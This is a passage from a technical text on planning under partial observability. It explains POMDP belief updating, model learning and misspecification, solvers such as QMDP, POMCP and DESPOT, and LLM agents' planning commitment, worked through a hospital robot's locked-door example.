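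A learned latent state comes from a network trained to compress the history into whatever helps it predict. Such a network can be fast. In *A Pretrained Model for Bayesian Filtering in Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems* (2026), the pretrained network FilterFM took 0.11 to 0.18 milliseconds per step on 12 simulated systems, compared with 0.35 to 6.9 milliseconds for a particle filter. The numbers in a latent state vector need not be probabilities of anything a person can name, which makes errors like the double-counted glare harder to find.

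### Where the transition and observation models come from

**Engineering knowledge.** Physics, equipment data and people who know the building can supply much of a model. Li shows how quickly such knowledge narrows a belief. If we know only that something was in Shanghai an hour ago, it could be almost anywhere. If we also know that it is an aeroplane, it is in east Asia, and if it has been flying west, it is somewhere around Wuhan. For the hospital door, security staff can give the locking times, and a technician can measure the camera's error rate on doors whose locks someone has checked by hand.

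If the log records the true state, the builder can estimate the model's probabilities by counting. If it records only observations, counting is not enough. Suppose the camera takes one picture per night and reads "locked" on 42% of nights. The door could be locked on 40% of nights and the camera right 90% of the time, or the door could be locked on 42% of nights and the camera always right. A longer log of single readings cannot distinguish these two models. Taking two pictures per night can, if their errors are independent, because the two readings would match on 82% of nights with the imperfect camera and on every night with the perfect one. Even then, the log cannot show which hidden state is "locked", because a door locked on 60% of nights and a camera that is wrong 90% of the time would fit it equally well.

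*From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) compares two families of methods for learning a model from logged data. Spectral methods recover the model from statistical relations between successive observations, but the standard ones require at least as many possible observations as hidden states. Likelihood methods, which look for the model that makes the logged observations most probable, do not have this restriction. But a model can fit the observations almost as well as the true one and still have the wrong probabilities. The paper proves a bound on this error, up to a relabelling of the hidden states. The bound depends on how clearly the observations separate the states and on how the data were collected, including whether the logging policy tried every action often enough.

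**A program written by an LLM.** An LLM can turn what it learned in training about doors, keys and cameras into code. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents POMDP Coder, a method that gives an LLM ten human demonstrations and a definition of the states, actions and observations. The LLM writes short programs for the starting belief, transitions, observations and rewards. POMDP Coder then finds the logged events that the programs could never produce and returns them to the LLM, which repairs the programs. On two classic problems and five simulated grid worlds, the method matched or beat learned lookup tables, imitation of the demonstrations and direct use of the LLM as a planner. In a test with a real robot that searched rooms for an apple, the LLM inferred from the demonstrations that the apple was always on one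 type of furniture.

The method has two weaknesses. It needs the true states after each episode, which a robot outside a simulator rarely gets. It also rewards models that are too vague, because it scores a model by whether each event is possible. A program in which the camera is right half the time would pass as easily as one with the correct accuracy of 90%.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for access to hidden states. Its method, Pinductor, runs a particle filter with each candidate program and scores how well the resulting beliefs explain the observations. On the easy level of the game MineSweeper, Pinductor won 67% of games, the same as POMDP Coder, which had access to the hidden states. After three practice episodes, it performed about as well as DreamerV3, a learned latent-state method, did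 after a thousand, though DreamerV3 did better on two tasks. Most of Pinductor's performance came from its repair loop. On a grid world with lava, the model from a single LLM request won 8% of episodes, while the full process won 83%.

Pinductor did worse than POMDP Coder on a block-stacking task, winning 60% of the time against 100%. Six and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the demonstrations, which did not establish what the gripper does at the end of the row. The results also vary from run to run. When they sent the LLM the same request 50 times, 36% of the models it returned for this task were exactly correct. People still had to choose which variables the state contains, and all the tests used small symbolic worlds. *CASSANDRA* (2026) reports a similar limitation in earlier work of this kind, which it finds has trouble with rich probability distributions. Performance was better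 with more capable LLMs, so newer ones may improve it further. For now, an LLM is a good source of a first draft of the model, which a builder should test against logs the LLM was not given.

### Doubt about the model itself

Suppose the 0.4 for the hospital door comes from ten visits, and the door was locked on four of them. Let p be the true share of nights on which the door is locked, and suppose that before the visits every p between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. Bayes' rule then gives a Beta(5, 7) distribution as the belief about p. Its mean is 5/12, or about 0.417, as if the robot had made two more visits and found the door locked once and open once. With 95% probability, p lies between about 0.17 and 0.69.

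That range includes 0.3, the point at which the best route changes if the robot cannot check the lock first. There is about a 21% chance that p is below 0.3 and the short route is better. For a single trip, this uncertainty doesn't affect the choice of route, because the average time on the short route, 4 + 10p minutes, depends only on the mean of p. With a mean of 0.417, the short route takes 8.2 minutes on average, so the robot should take the 7-minute long route. Over many trips, the uncertainty matters because the robot can learn about p as it goes.

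**Bayes-adaptive planning** includes uncertainty about the model in the state. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) credits the Bayes-adaptive POMDP to Ross and colleagues and describes it as a way to turn a learning problem into a planning problem. The expanded state combines the world's state with a set of counts, such as "5 locked, 7 open", and each visit to the door adds one to a count. If the robot cannot see the lock directly, it cannot be sure which count to raise, so it holds a belief over the counts too.

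A planner that looks ahead can then work out whether an experiment is likely to save more time than it uses. The first test of the short route loses 1.2 minutes on average. If the robot knew p exactly, it would save about 0.14 minutes per trip. Over ten trips it would save at most 1.4 minutes, barely enough to make up for one test, but over 1,000 trips it could save up to 140 minutes, so a few tests are worthwhile. Five open doors in a row would bring the mean below 0.3. The number of possible counts multiplies with every step, so in practice planners consider only a sample of them.

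**The epistemic POMDP** applies the same idea to a trained agent that must perform somewhere new. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that such an agent faces partial observability even when it can see the whole state, because its training data are consistent with many MDPs and it does not know which one it is in. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP therefore takes place in an MDP drawn from the agent's belief, and the agent is not told which one.

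One example is a robot that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map or peek through the windows, and peeking works 95% of the time. The robot can learn every map in the training zoos perfectly, so standard training teaches it to trust the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and peeking is better if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly. The best policy for a new place can even use actions that are not optimal in any of the MDPs the agent considers possible.

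In one experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, an agent had to keep guessing what an image showed until it was right. An agent trained with DQN, a standard method, repeated the same wrong guess forever, because in training its first guess had always been right. If an agent gives one label a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, trying the likelier label first and then the other takes 1.2 guesses on average. The best policy without memory picks labels at random in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities, here 2 to 1, and takes 1.8. They also built a practical approximation that trains four linked policies on different samples of the training levels. On four video games with 200 training levels each, it beat PPO, another standard method, on new levels in three and matched it in the fourth.

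**Worst-case planning** does not assign a probability to each model. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes an uncertainty set of every transition model the builder considers plausible, such as all those consistent with a dataset. The planner then chooses the policy with the highest expected return under the worst model in the set. Suppose the door had been locked on two visits out of ten. The mean of p would be 0.25, and a planner using that mean would take the short route, which would average 6.5 minutes. A worst-case planner using the 95% range, 0.06 to 0.52, would take the long route, because the short route averages 9.2 minutes when p is 0.52.

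Finding the best worst-case policy is NP-hard for general sets. According to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), researchers therefore commonly assume that the set splits into separate parts for each state. This makes the problem tractable but can make the planner too cautious. If the route has 20 doors, the planner prepares for all 20 to be at the top of their ranges at once, even if the hospital's records make that very unlikely.

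### When every candidate model is wrong

All the methods so far assume that the truth is among the models they consider. When it is not, the models are misspecified, and more data do not lead to the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under certain conditions, the belief then concentrates around the models closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. Belief in the closest model can become very firm even if that model is poor.

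Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, that staff lock the door on 20% of nights or on 80%, when they actually lock it on 50%. Each locked night multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each open night divides them by four. After 100 nights, 55 locked and 45 open would be an ordinary result, yet it would put the odds at about a million to one in favour of 80%. A few weeks later the robot could be just as sure of 20%. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) analyses a case of this kind, in which a Bayesian becomes strongly convinced that one of two equally bad hypotheses is better. A missing hypothesis has a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. The Cruise car had no category for a collision that left a person underneath, so better updating among its existing categories could not have led it to conclude that this had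 happened.

In moving systems, errors can also build up. *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that each prediction with the wrong dynamics can add a new error. For example, a parked robot may be sliding 1 cm per step down a ramp while its Kalman filter treats it as stationary. The filter averages all its position readings, so after 100 steps the estimate is about 50 cm behind. If each reading has a standard deviation of 5 cm, the filter reports an uncertainty of 0.5 cm. Each new reading now moves the estimate only about a hundredth of the way toward that reading. The usual protection against faulty sensors is to ignore occasional outliers, but *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) points out that such methods cannot handle a systematic error, because if every reading looked like an outlier they would ignore them all.

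Each way of handling doubt about the model fails differently:

- A Bayes-adaptive planner learns the numbers in its model but not a new structure. If its model assumes that p never changes, long experience makes it slow to react. Suppose it has seen 1,000 nights with the door locked on one in ten, and a new rule raises that to four in ten. At one visit a night, its estimate would take more than five years to pass 0.3.
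- Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee, that performance in the epistemic POMDP equals expected performance in the new environment, holds only if the starting belief correctly describes where new environments come from. A robot trained on hospitals with swing doors has no such guarantee in one with sliding doors.
- A worst-case planner's guarantee covers every model in its set and none outside it. Its caution can still help. With two locked doors in ten visits, it would already be on the right route if the true p were 0.4.

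The most direct sign of a wrong model is a run of surprising observations. The denominator of the correction step is the predicted probability of each observation, so a builder can log it without extra computation. The sliding robot's readings end up about 50 cm from their predicted positions, when the filter expects errors of about 5 cm. A single surprise may be bad luck, but errors that persist, or that all point the same way, suggest a fault in the structure of the model. Improbable observations are a better warning sign than large changes in belief, because after 1,000 nights even an unexpected locked door barely moves the estimate of p.

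Poor calibration is another sign. When the robot that double-counts glare reports 98%, the door is locked only about 86% of the time. But a well-calibrated model can still be misspecified. Suppose staff lock the door only on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. A robot that does not track the day of the week will settle on p = 0.43, which matches the overall record. It will take the long route every night and average 7 minutes, while a robot that knew the pattern would average 5.3. Sorting the forecasts by weekday would expose the error, but someone would have to think of checking weekdays. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) states that, in general, no test can establish that a model is well specified, although tests can show that it is misspecified.

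## Planning from a belief

A belief gives the hospital robot a probability that the door is locked, but it does not determine which route to take. To choose a route, the robot needs a policy that specifies an action for every belief it may reach, including those it would form only after future observations.

### A POMDP as an MDP over beliefs

Since a correctly computed belief summarises the whole past, an agent can treat beliefs as states. Kaelbling and colleagues call the resulting problem, which keeps the original actions, the belief MDP. If the agent holds belief b and takes action a, each possible observation o leads to one new belief bₐₒ, which the agent computes with the usual update. The probability of reaching bₐₒ is Pr(o | a, b), the denominator of the correction step. The reward for a is its average reward over the states the agent might be in.

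The agent always knows its own belief, so the belief MDP is fully observable and has an ordinary Bellman equation:

V*(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V*(bₐₒ) ]

The first sum is the expected immediate reward. The second averages over what the agent might observe next, assuming the agent then acts as well as its new belief allows.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probability of each state, so the reward averaged over that belief is the true expected reward. They are answering the objection that averaging seems to reward an agent merely for believing it is in a good state. Their argument doesn't hold if the model is wrong. For example, a robot that counts the same glare twice will plan with too much confidence in its reading.

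Even for one door there are infinitely many beliefs, one for each probability between 0 and 1, so value iteration can't work through them one at a time.

### The door, with a chance to look first

Suppose the robot can stop within view of the lock and check it with its camera, which is right 90% of the time. Checking takes 0.5 minutes. If the camera reads "open", the robot takes the short route, and if it reads "locked", it takes the long one. When the door is in fact open, this plan takes 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.8 minutes on average. When the door is locked, it takes 0.5 + 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 14 = 8.2 minutes.

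| Plan | Door open (0.6) | Door locked (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the short route | 4 | 14 | 8.0 |
| Take the long route | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Look, then choose | 4.8 | 8.2 | 6.16 |

Looking first saves 0.84 minutes compared with the long route. A perfect look that took no time would save 1.8 minutes. The difference of 0.96 minutes consists of 0.5 minutes for the look itself and 0.46 minutes lost to the camera's mistakes.

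A second look is not worth the time. After a "locked" reading, even a contrary second reading would only bring the probability back to 0.4, where the long route is still better. After an "open" reading, a second look has about a 16% chance of giving a "locked" reading, which would change the route and save one minute. The second look would therefore save about 0.16 minutes on average, but it takes 0.5 minutes.

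Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between acting to change the world and acting to gain information, because in general every action does both. A robot that stops to ask for directions also arrives later, and one that drives into a dead end learns that it is a dead end. If the hospital's two routes shared a first stretch with a view of the lock, driving along it would both bring the robot closer to the ward and give it a reading. The reading would take no extra time, and the average trip would fall to 5.66 minutes. In the Bellman equation, what any action reveals affects its score only through the better choices the agent can make later.

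### Why the best expected return is piecewise linear and convex

"Look, then choose" is a small policy tree. A policy tree specifies a first action, then the next action for each possible observation, and so on to the last step. Each tree has a fixed expected return α(s) from each state s, so an agent with belief b that follows the tree has an expected return of Σₛ b(s) α(s), which is linear in b. If the door is locked with probability p, the three plans take 4 + 10p, 7, and 4.8 + 3.4p minutes on average.

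With a finite number of steps there are finitely many trees, and the agent picks the best one for its belief. The best expected return is therefore the maximum of a finite set of linear functions, which makes it piecewise linear and convex. In the door example, the return is minus the number of minutes, and the graph of the best expected return has three straight pieces that meet at p = 0.12 and p = 0.65. The robot should take the short route when p is below 0.12, look when p is between 0.12 and 0.65, and take the long route when p is above 0.65.

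Convexity means that the graph sags in the middle. A robot that is certain of the lock's state takes 4 or 7 minutes. A straight line between those ends gives 5.2 minutes at p = 0.4, which is the average time if the robot always knew the lock's state, but the best it can do without that knowledge is 6.16 minutes. An observation moves the belief up or down while keeping its average the same, so on a convex graph the expected return after an observation is never lower than before it. Observing can still be a net loss if it takes more time than the information saves.

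The number of policy trees grows very fast with the number of steps. With three actions and two observations, there are 27 two-step trees and more than 14 million four-step trees. Most are useless, such as the tree in which the robot looks at the lock and then takes the long route whatever it sees. Exact solvers delete a tree if, at every belief, some other tree is at least as good. It need not be the same tree at each belief.

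When the process has no fixed end, the best discounted return is still convex in the belief but may have infinitely many linear pieces. The best return over a long enough finite horizon approximates it to any desired accuracy.

### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues use a small puzzle to show what optimal policies look like. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward scores +10, and opening the tiger's door scores −100. The agent can also listen, which scores −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

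With no information, the agent gets an average reward of (10 − 100) / 2 = −45 for opening a door. After one sound, it is 85% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door gives an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still worse than the −1 for listening again. After two sounds from the same side, the probability that the tiger is there is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.970, and opening the other door gives an average of about +6.7.

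With two steps left, the best policy never opens a door on the first, however sure the agent is of the tiger's location. Opening a door would reset the tiger's position, and the agent would not know where the tiger was for the last step, so listening first and opening afterwards does at least as well. Only five of the 27 two-step trees are ever useful, and all five begin with listening.

Over an unlimited run with discounting, the best policy is to listen until one side is ahead by two sounds, then open the other door. This takes about 2.7 sounds on average and yields an average reward of about 4.0 per round. Waiting for a lead of three would raise the reward per round to about 5.2, but rounds would last longer, and the average reward per step would fall from 1.08 to 0.98. While it runs, the agent only needs to count the lead, not compute a belief. If hearing is only 65% accurate, Kaelbling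 and colleagues find that the agent needs a lead of five, which requires a larger counter.

### QMDP and the price of looking

QMDP is a popular shortcut, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, applied to POMDPs too large for exact methods. It first solves the problem as an MDP, as though the agent could see the state, and obtains the best expected return V_MDP(s) for each state. It then picks the action that maximizes

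Σₛ b(s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V_MDP(s′) ]

The formula uses the belief only for the present step. After that, it uses returns that only an agent that sees the full state could earn, so it implicitly assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after one action, whatever that action is.

In the Tiger problem, an agent that could see the tiger would earn 10 at every step. QMDP therefore assigns the same future value to every action and compares only the immediate rewards, which are −1 for listening and 110q − 100 for opening a door that is safe with probability q. It opens a door once q exceeds 0.9.

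When the agent hears correctly 85% of the time, this happens to give the best policy, since one sound leaves q at 0.85 and two agreeing sounds raise it to 0.97. But QMDP chooses to listen only because listening loses little reward while a step passes. Its comparison of actions ignores how accurately the agent hears. At 65% accuracy, QMDP opens a door when one side leads by four sounds and q is 0.92, although the best policy waits for a lead of five. The chance of meeting the tiger is then 7.8% instead of 4.3%.

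The fault becomes plain if the agent can also stand still, which carries a penalty of 0.5 and gives it no information. QMDP then ranks standing still above listening at every belief, because standing still has the smaller penalty and QMDP assumes the agent will have perfect knowledge after either action. Starting from even odds, the agent stands still for ever. Sutton and Barto warn in their lecture slides, *Partial Observability*, that QMDP cannot produce policies that act to gain information.

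QMDP is still reasonable when the agent learns the state anyway as it pursues its goal, such as when a robot passes landmarks every few metres. It is also fast, and because it never underestimates the best achievable return, other planners use it as an upper bound.

### How hard the problem is

Summaries of the exact complexity results often omit their conditions. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that computing an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete when the agent observes the state only partially and the number of steps is finite and at most polynomial in the size of the problem. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any PSPACE-complete problem. With full observability, the same task is P-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

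The PSPACE result also places no limit on how large the policy may be. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers policies with a short description, again over finitely many steps. Finding the best of these is complete for NP^PP, a class that lies within PSPACE. It is still very hard in the worst case. (Planning for several agents who see different things is harder again.)

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable for infinite horizons. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every POMDP and every threshold, whether some policy's expected return exceeds the threshold.

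With discounting, this result rules out less than it seems to. At γ = 0.95, everything after the first 90 steps can change the return by only about 1% of the largest possible total, so a planner can estimate the best return to within that margin by solving a 90-step problem. If the best return is equal or very close to a threshold, the planner may never determine which side it falls on, but few builders need to know that. Without a discount, this argument fails because rewards in the distant future can matter as much as the next one.

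Finite problems remain hard in the worst case, and *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that even approximating the best policy is difficult. Many practical problems are easier than the worst case because a good policy has a short description, like the Tiger agent's counter, or because the agent can reach only a small part of the space of beliefs. The approximate solvers exploit one or both of these properties. In 1998, Kaelbling and colleagues reported that their exact algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. By 2010, an approximate planner was playing a game with about 10⁵⁶ states.

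### Point-based methods

An exact solver looks for the best policy tree at every belief. The point-based methods that Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2006) developed look only at a chosen set of beliefs, usually ones that the agent can reach. The solver applies the Bellman equation at each of these beliefs and keeps the α numbers of the best tree. It then adds more reachable beliefs and repeats.

If the hospital robot starts at p = 0.4 and looks once, its belief can move only to 0.069 or 0.857. Solving at these three points finds all three useful plans. Each plan's line extends across the whole range of p, so the lines also give values for beliefs the solver never visited. At p = 0.3, for example, the line for looking gives 5.82 minutes with no further solving. Every line belongs to a plan the robot could follow, so if the model is correct, the robot can achieve the return the solver reports.

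SARSOP, a widely used point-based solver, concentrates on beliefs that a near-optimal policy would reach. It does all its computation before the robot sets out, and the robot then only has to update its belief and look up an action. But if the hospital changes its locking rules, someone has to run the solver again.

### POMCP, step by step

An online planner uses the current belief to choose only the next action, then plans again after each observation. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, by Silver and Veness, presents an online planner called POMCP. It uses a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward, so the builder need not write out any probabilities. POMCP stores the belief as a set of particles and grows a tree whose nodes are sequences of actions and observations, called histories. For each node it records the number of visits,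 the average return and the simulated states that reached it.

1. Draw a state at random from the particles for the current belief.
2. At each node, choose the action with the highest score, V(ha) + c √(log N(h) / N(ha)). V(ha) is the average return so far after action a in history h, and the N terms count visits. The second part is a bonus for actions that few simulations have tried. After 100 visits, it is 0.68c for an action tried 10 times and 0.23c for one tried 90 times.
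3. Pass the state and the action to the simulator, and follow the branch for the observation that comes back.
4. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it as a new node. Finish the run with a simple rule, such as random actions, until discounting makes further rewards negligible.
5. Update the counts and average returns of every node on the path, and store the simulated states there.
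6. Repeat until time runs out, then take the action with the highest average return.
7. After the real observation, make the matching node the new root and discard the rest of the tree. The particles stored at that node are the new belief.

If the robot at the hospital door looks and the camera reads "locked", the particles at the matching node already represent a belief of about 0.857, because the simulations used to choose the action also carried out the update.

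Silver and Veness proved that the estimates converge to the best expected returns in any finite-horizon POMDP, given a correct belief and a suitable c. In the game Battleship, which has about 10¹⁸ possible arrangements of ships, POMCP sank the fleet more than 50 moves sooner on average than random play, but simulations without a search tree did almost as well. The tree helped more in a version of Pac-Man where the player cannot see all the ghosts. Without hints about good moves, POMCP scored 260, compared with 130 for simulations without a tree.

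POMCP has two known weaknesses. First, if no simulation produced the observation that actually occurs, the matching node has no particles. Silver and Veness reduce this risk by adding altered copies of existing particles, for instance with two ships swapped in Battleship. Second, unlucky early simulations can steer the search away from a good action for an extremely long time, even though it is guaranteed to converge eventually.

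### DESPOT

DESPOT limits the search by fixing the chance events in advance. It draws K scenarios, each with a starting state and a list of random numbers that determine the outcome of every chance event. It looks for the policy tree with the best average over all K scenarios. The search tree includes every action but only the observations that occur in some scenario. With 5 actions, 1.5 million possible observations and three steps, a full tree would have about 4 × 10²⁰ nodes at its deepest level, while 500 scenarios give at most 62,500.

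A policy can fit the scenarios too closely. If almost every scenario produces a different observation, a large policy tree can respond separately to each one, as though the observation revealed the hidden state. To prevent this, DESPOT subtracts a penalty λ for each decision point in the tree. Ye and colleagues proved that if a good policy of size |π| exists, on the order of |π| ln(|π||A||Z|) scenarios are enough to find one nearly as good, where |A| and |Z| are the numbers of actions and observations. This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of observations, so even millions of them are manageable.

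Ye and colleagues compared the solvers, giving the online ones one second to plan each move. Higher scores are better, and a dash means the problem was too large for the solver to run.

| Problem | States | SARSOP | POMCP | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Crossing | 10 | −7.40 | −20.00 | −7.40 |
| Tag (chase a hidden target) | 870 | −6.03 | −7.14 | −6.23 |
| Laser Tag (1.5 million observations) | 4,830 | – | −19.58 | −8.45 |
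| Rock Sample, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 21.56 | 18.10 | 21.75 |
| Rock Sample, 15 rocks | 7.4 million | – | 12.23 | 18.64 |
| Partly hidden Pac-Man | about 10⁵⁶ | – | 294 | 318 |

The table probably overstates DESPOT's advantage somewhat. DESPOT's developers ran the tests, and in both Tag problems POMCP had to finish its simulations with a cruder rule. Ye and colleagues designed Bridge Crossing specifically to expose POMCP's worst case. Silver and Veness had reported higher POMCP scores for Rock Sample than the table shows, 20.01 with 11 rocks and 15.32 with 15, though DESPOT's scores are higher still.

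### Choosing a solver

For a problem with up to several hundred thousand states, a manageable number of observations and a model that rarely changes, a point-based solver is the natural first choice. Its results are the best or nearly the best in the table, it needs little computation on the robot, and a tester can examine the finished policy before anyone relies on it. If the problem is much larger, or the only model is a simulator, POMCP is the easiest to set up. DESPOT takes more work, because the builder must control the simulator's random numbers, provide a fallback policy and an upper bound, and tune λ. That work is most likely to be worthwhile when there are very many possible observations or when POMCP's results vary for no clear reason. DESPOT has driven a golf cart among pedestrians in real time.

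A builder can also combine the approaches by computing a rough policy in advance and having an online planner use it to finish its simulations. The hospital door problem doesn't require any of these methods, because with one look allowed there are only six policy trees, which a person can compare by hand.

A planner that samples scenarios can miss rare dangers. If the chance that a person is under the vehicle is one in a thousand, 500 independently drawn scenarios will include no such case 61% of the time, and the planner will then choose as if the danger did not exist. To reduce this risk, the builder can sample dangerous states more often than they occur and lower their weight to compensate.

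### Long and short plans by LLM agents

LLM agents usually plan without these solvers, which need a complete model of the problem, but they still have to decide how far ahead to commit. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) compares two approaches. A conservative agent plans only as far as its observations support, then observes again. An aggressive agent guesses every missing fact, plans all the way to the goal, and replans when the environment rejects an action.

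The experiments used three models, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, in two text-based worlds. In Coin Collector, the agent must fetch a coin from a named room, one of nine, without knowing how the rooms connect. Some aggressive agents also received statistics, for example that one room lies east of another 86% of the time. In a version of the household simulator ALFWorld, the agent must find an object somewhere in five rooms and move it to a given place, using only common sense to guess where things are kept. Each world had 100 problems.

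For Coin Collector with the connections hidden, averaging the three models' results when the LLM wrote the plan itself gives:

| Strategy | Solved | Failed attempts per problem | LLM calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 100% | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 99% | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Aggressive at first, then conservative, with statistics | 100% | 1.05 | 2.87 |

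Nearly every agent reached the goal, so the strategies differ mainly in how many calls they used and how many attempts failed. With statistics, the aggressive agents used 1.84 fewer calls per problem but made 1.49 more failed attempts. That trade is worthwhile only if a failed attempt is less harmful than about 1.2 extra calls. Without statistics, the threshold drops to about a fifth of a call. In Coin Collector, a failed attempt is a harmless move into a wall, but the same trade would be very bad for an agent that can delete a database.

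Results on ALFWorld were similar for the two models that ran all 100 problems. DeepSeek-Flash averaged 2.83 failed attempts with aggressive plans and 1.33 with conservative ones, while Qwen3.8-27B averaged 2.67 and 0.14. The conservative agents needed 1.5 to 2 times as many calls as the aggressive ones. With Gemini-3-Flash, the conservative agent used slightly fewer calls, but that model ran only ten problems, too few to conclude much.

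Huang and colleagues also had the LLMs write a formal description of the world for a classical planner to use, but this worked less well. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.8-27B solved 26% of problems this way with aggressive assumptions and 30% with conservative ones. Many failures were unrelated to commitment. In Coin Collector, for example, DeepSeek-Flash's conservative version failed mostly because it did not update the agent's location in the description.

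The formal descriptions also show how the models used the statistics. A classical planner accepts only facts, so an aggressive LLM had to either state a connection that holds 86% of the time as true or leave it out. It usually included the likely connections. Three independent connections that each hold 84% of the time are all present only 59% of the time, so a plan that relies on all three fails in about two cases out of five. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes restored a likely connection even after observing that it was absent, although by Bayes' rule that observation reduces the connection's probability to zero.

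The statistics came from the test problems themselves, so they were exactly right, which favours the agents that relied on them. The conservative agents never received the statistics, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having the information from the effect of committing to it. Huang and colleagues leave to future work an agent that uses the statistics only to decide where to explore next, which is closer to what a planner with a belief would do.

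## Choosing between an explicit model and learned memory

A builder can keep a belief in a separate module, as in the hospital robot, where a filter tracks the lock's state and a planner chooses the route. Most LLM agents instead choose each action directly from a log of past steps, so any estimate of the lock's state exists only in the network's internal activity. A robot controller that stores its history in a learned latent state also has no separate belief module.

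Either design may contain a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous, covering everything from learned simulators to video generators. Here it means something that determines, at least roughly, the probabilities of future states or observations.

### The case for each design

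An explicit belief is easy to inspect and correct. If the robot takes the long route, an engineer can see that it put the probability of a locked door at 0.857 and compare that with the security records. If the locking rule changes, the engineer can update the model by changing a number.

Equivalent evidence also produces the same explicit belief. As long as nobody touches the lock, the independent readings "locked, locked, open" and "open, locked, locked" both leave the odds at 6 to 1, but an LLM receives them as different texts. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue in *Belief-State Engine* that an LLM's choices can therefore differ even when Bayes' rule gives the same belief, and that long logs are often truncated or summarised before they reach the model. Xu and Fekri (2026) add in *NeSyFS* that redundant and irrelevant material in a full history can mislead an LLM.

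A belief is a function of the history, so a policy that reads the whole history has access to everything a filter could compute. Chattopadhayay and Halder concede this point, and the case for learned memory starts from it. The policy may also have access to information that the filter discards. A filter that counts the same glare twice keeps only one overconfident number, while the log still contains two identical readings taken from the same spot a moment apart. A capable model might notice the problem even though nobody included glare in the state. Learned memory also doesn't require anyone to list the hidden states in advance, which may be impossible for an agent that handles email or repairs software. On this view, the model can already work out what it needs from a long record, and a hand-built filter only adds errors.

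Some designs fall between an explicit model and learned memory. *PABU* (2026) describes an LLM agent that keeps an estimate of the current situation and uses it to choose actions. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) separates beliefs from actions by expressing uncertainty about the state in words. Xu and Fekri store facts as linked triplets, such as an object, a relation and a place, and delete those that go out of date. The triplets are easier to read than a log, but each one is either present or absent, so the store itself doesn't record that a door is probably locked.

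### Bets that reveal a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have an internal model of the world, at least when that world is fully observed. For such agents, this rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal one.

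In their proof, a tester offers the agent bets. Suppose the agent is a robot facing a stiff door that opens on 60% of pushes, each independent of the last. The robot must first press a left-hand button, betting that the door will open at most k times in ten pushes, or a right-hand button, betting that it will open more than k times. When k is 5, the door opens more than five times with probability 63%, so a competent robot presses the right-hand button. When k is 6, the door opens at most six times with probability 62%, so it presses the left-hand one. From this switch at 6, the tester can estimate the transition probability as (6 − ½)/10 = 0.55, using only the robot's choices. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at 60 and the estimate is 0.595.

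The agent need not be perfect. Let δ be its failure rate, meaning that on every goal with up to n stages its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues show that the error in the recovered probability p is then at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A bet on 100 pushes has 201 stages. For the stiff door, an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5) still reveals p to within 0.07. An agent that can pursue goals with very many stages must therefore encode the transition probabilities accurately, even if it often fails.

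The theorem assumes that the world is finite, that its probabilities don't change, that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the agent's policy involves no randomness. The proof uses only the bets, so the agent does not have to be good at every conceivable goal. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that didn't meet the competence assumption, in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, yet the average error in the recovered probabilities was low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

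A competent agent can still be ignorant of its environment in two ways. An agent that pursues only goals due on the very next step can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities. An agent may also ignore rare events. If a door jams on one push in a thousand, an agent that assumes it never jams will still place every bet on 100 pushes correctly, because there is a 90% chance of no jam. It would count as fully competent on those bets without knowing that the door can jam.

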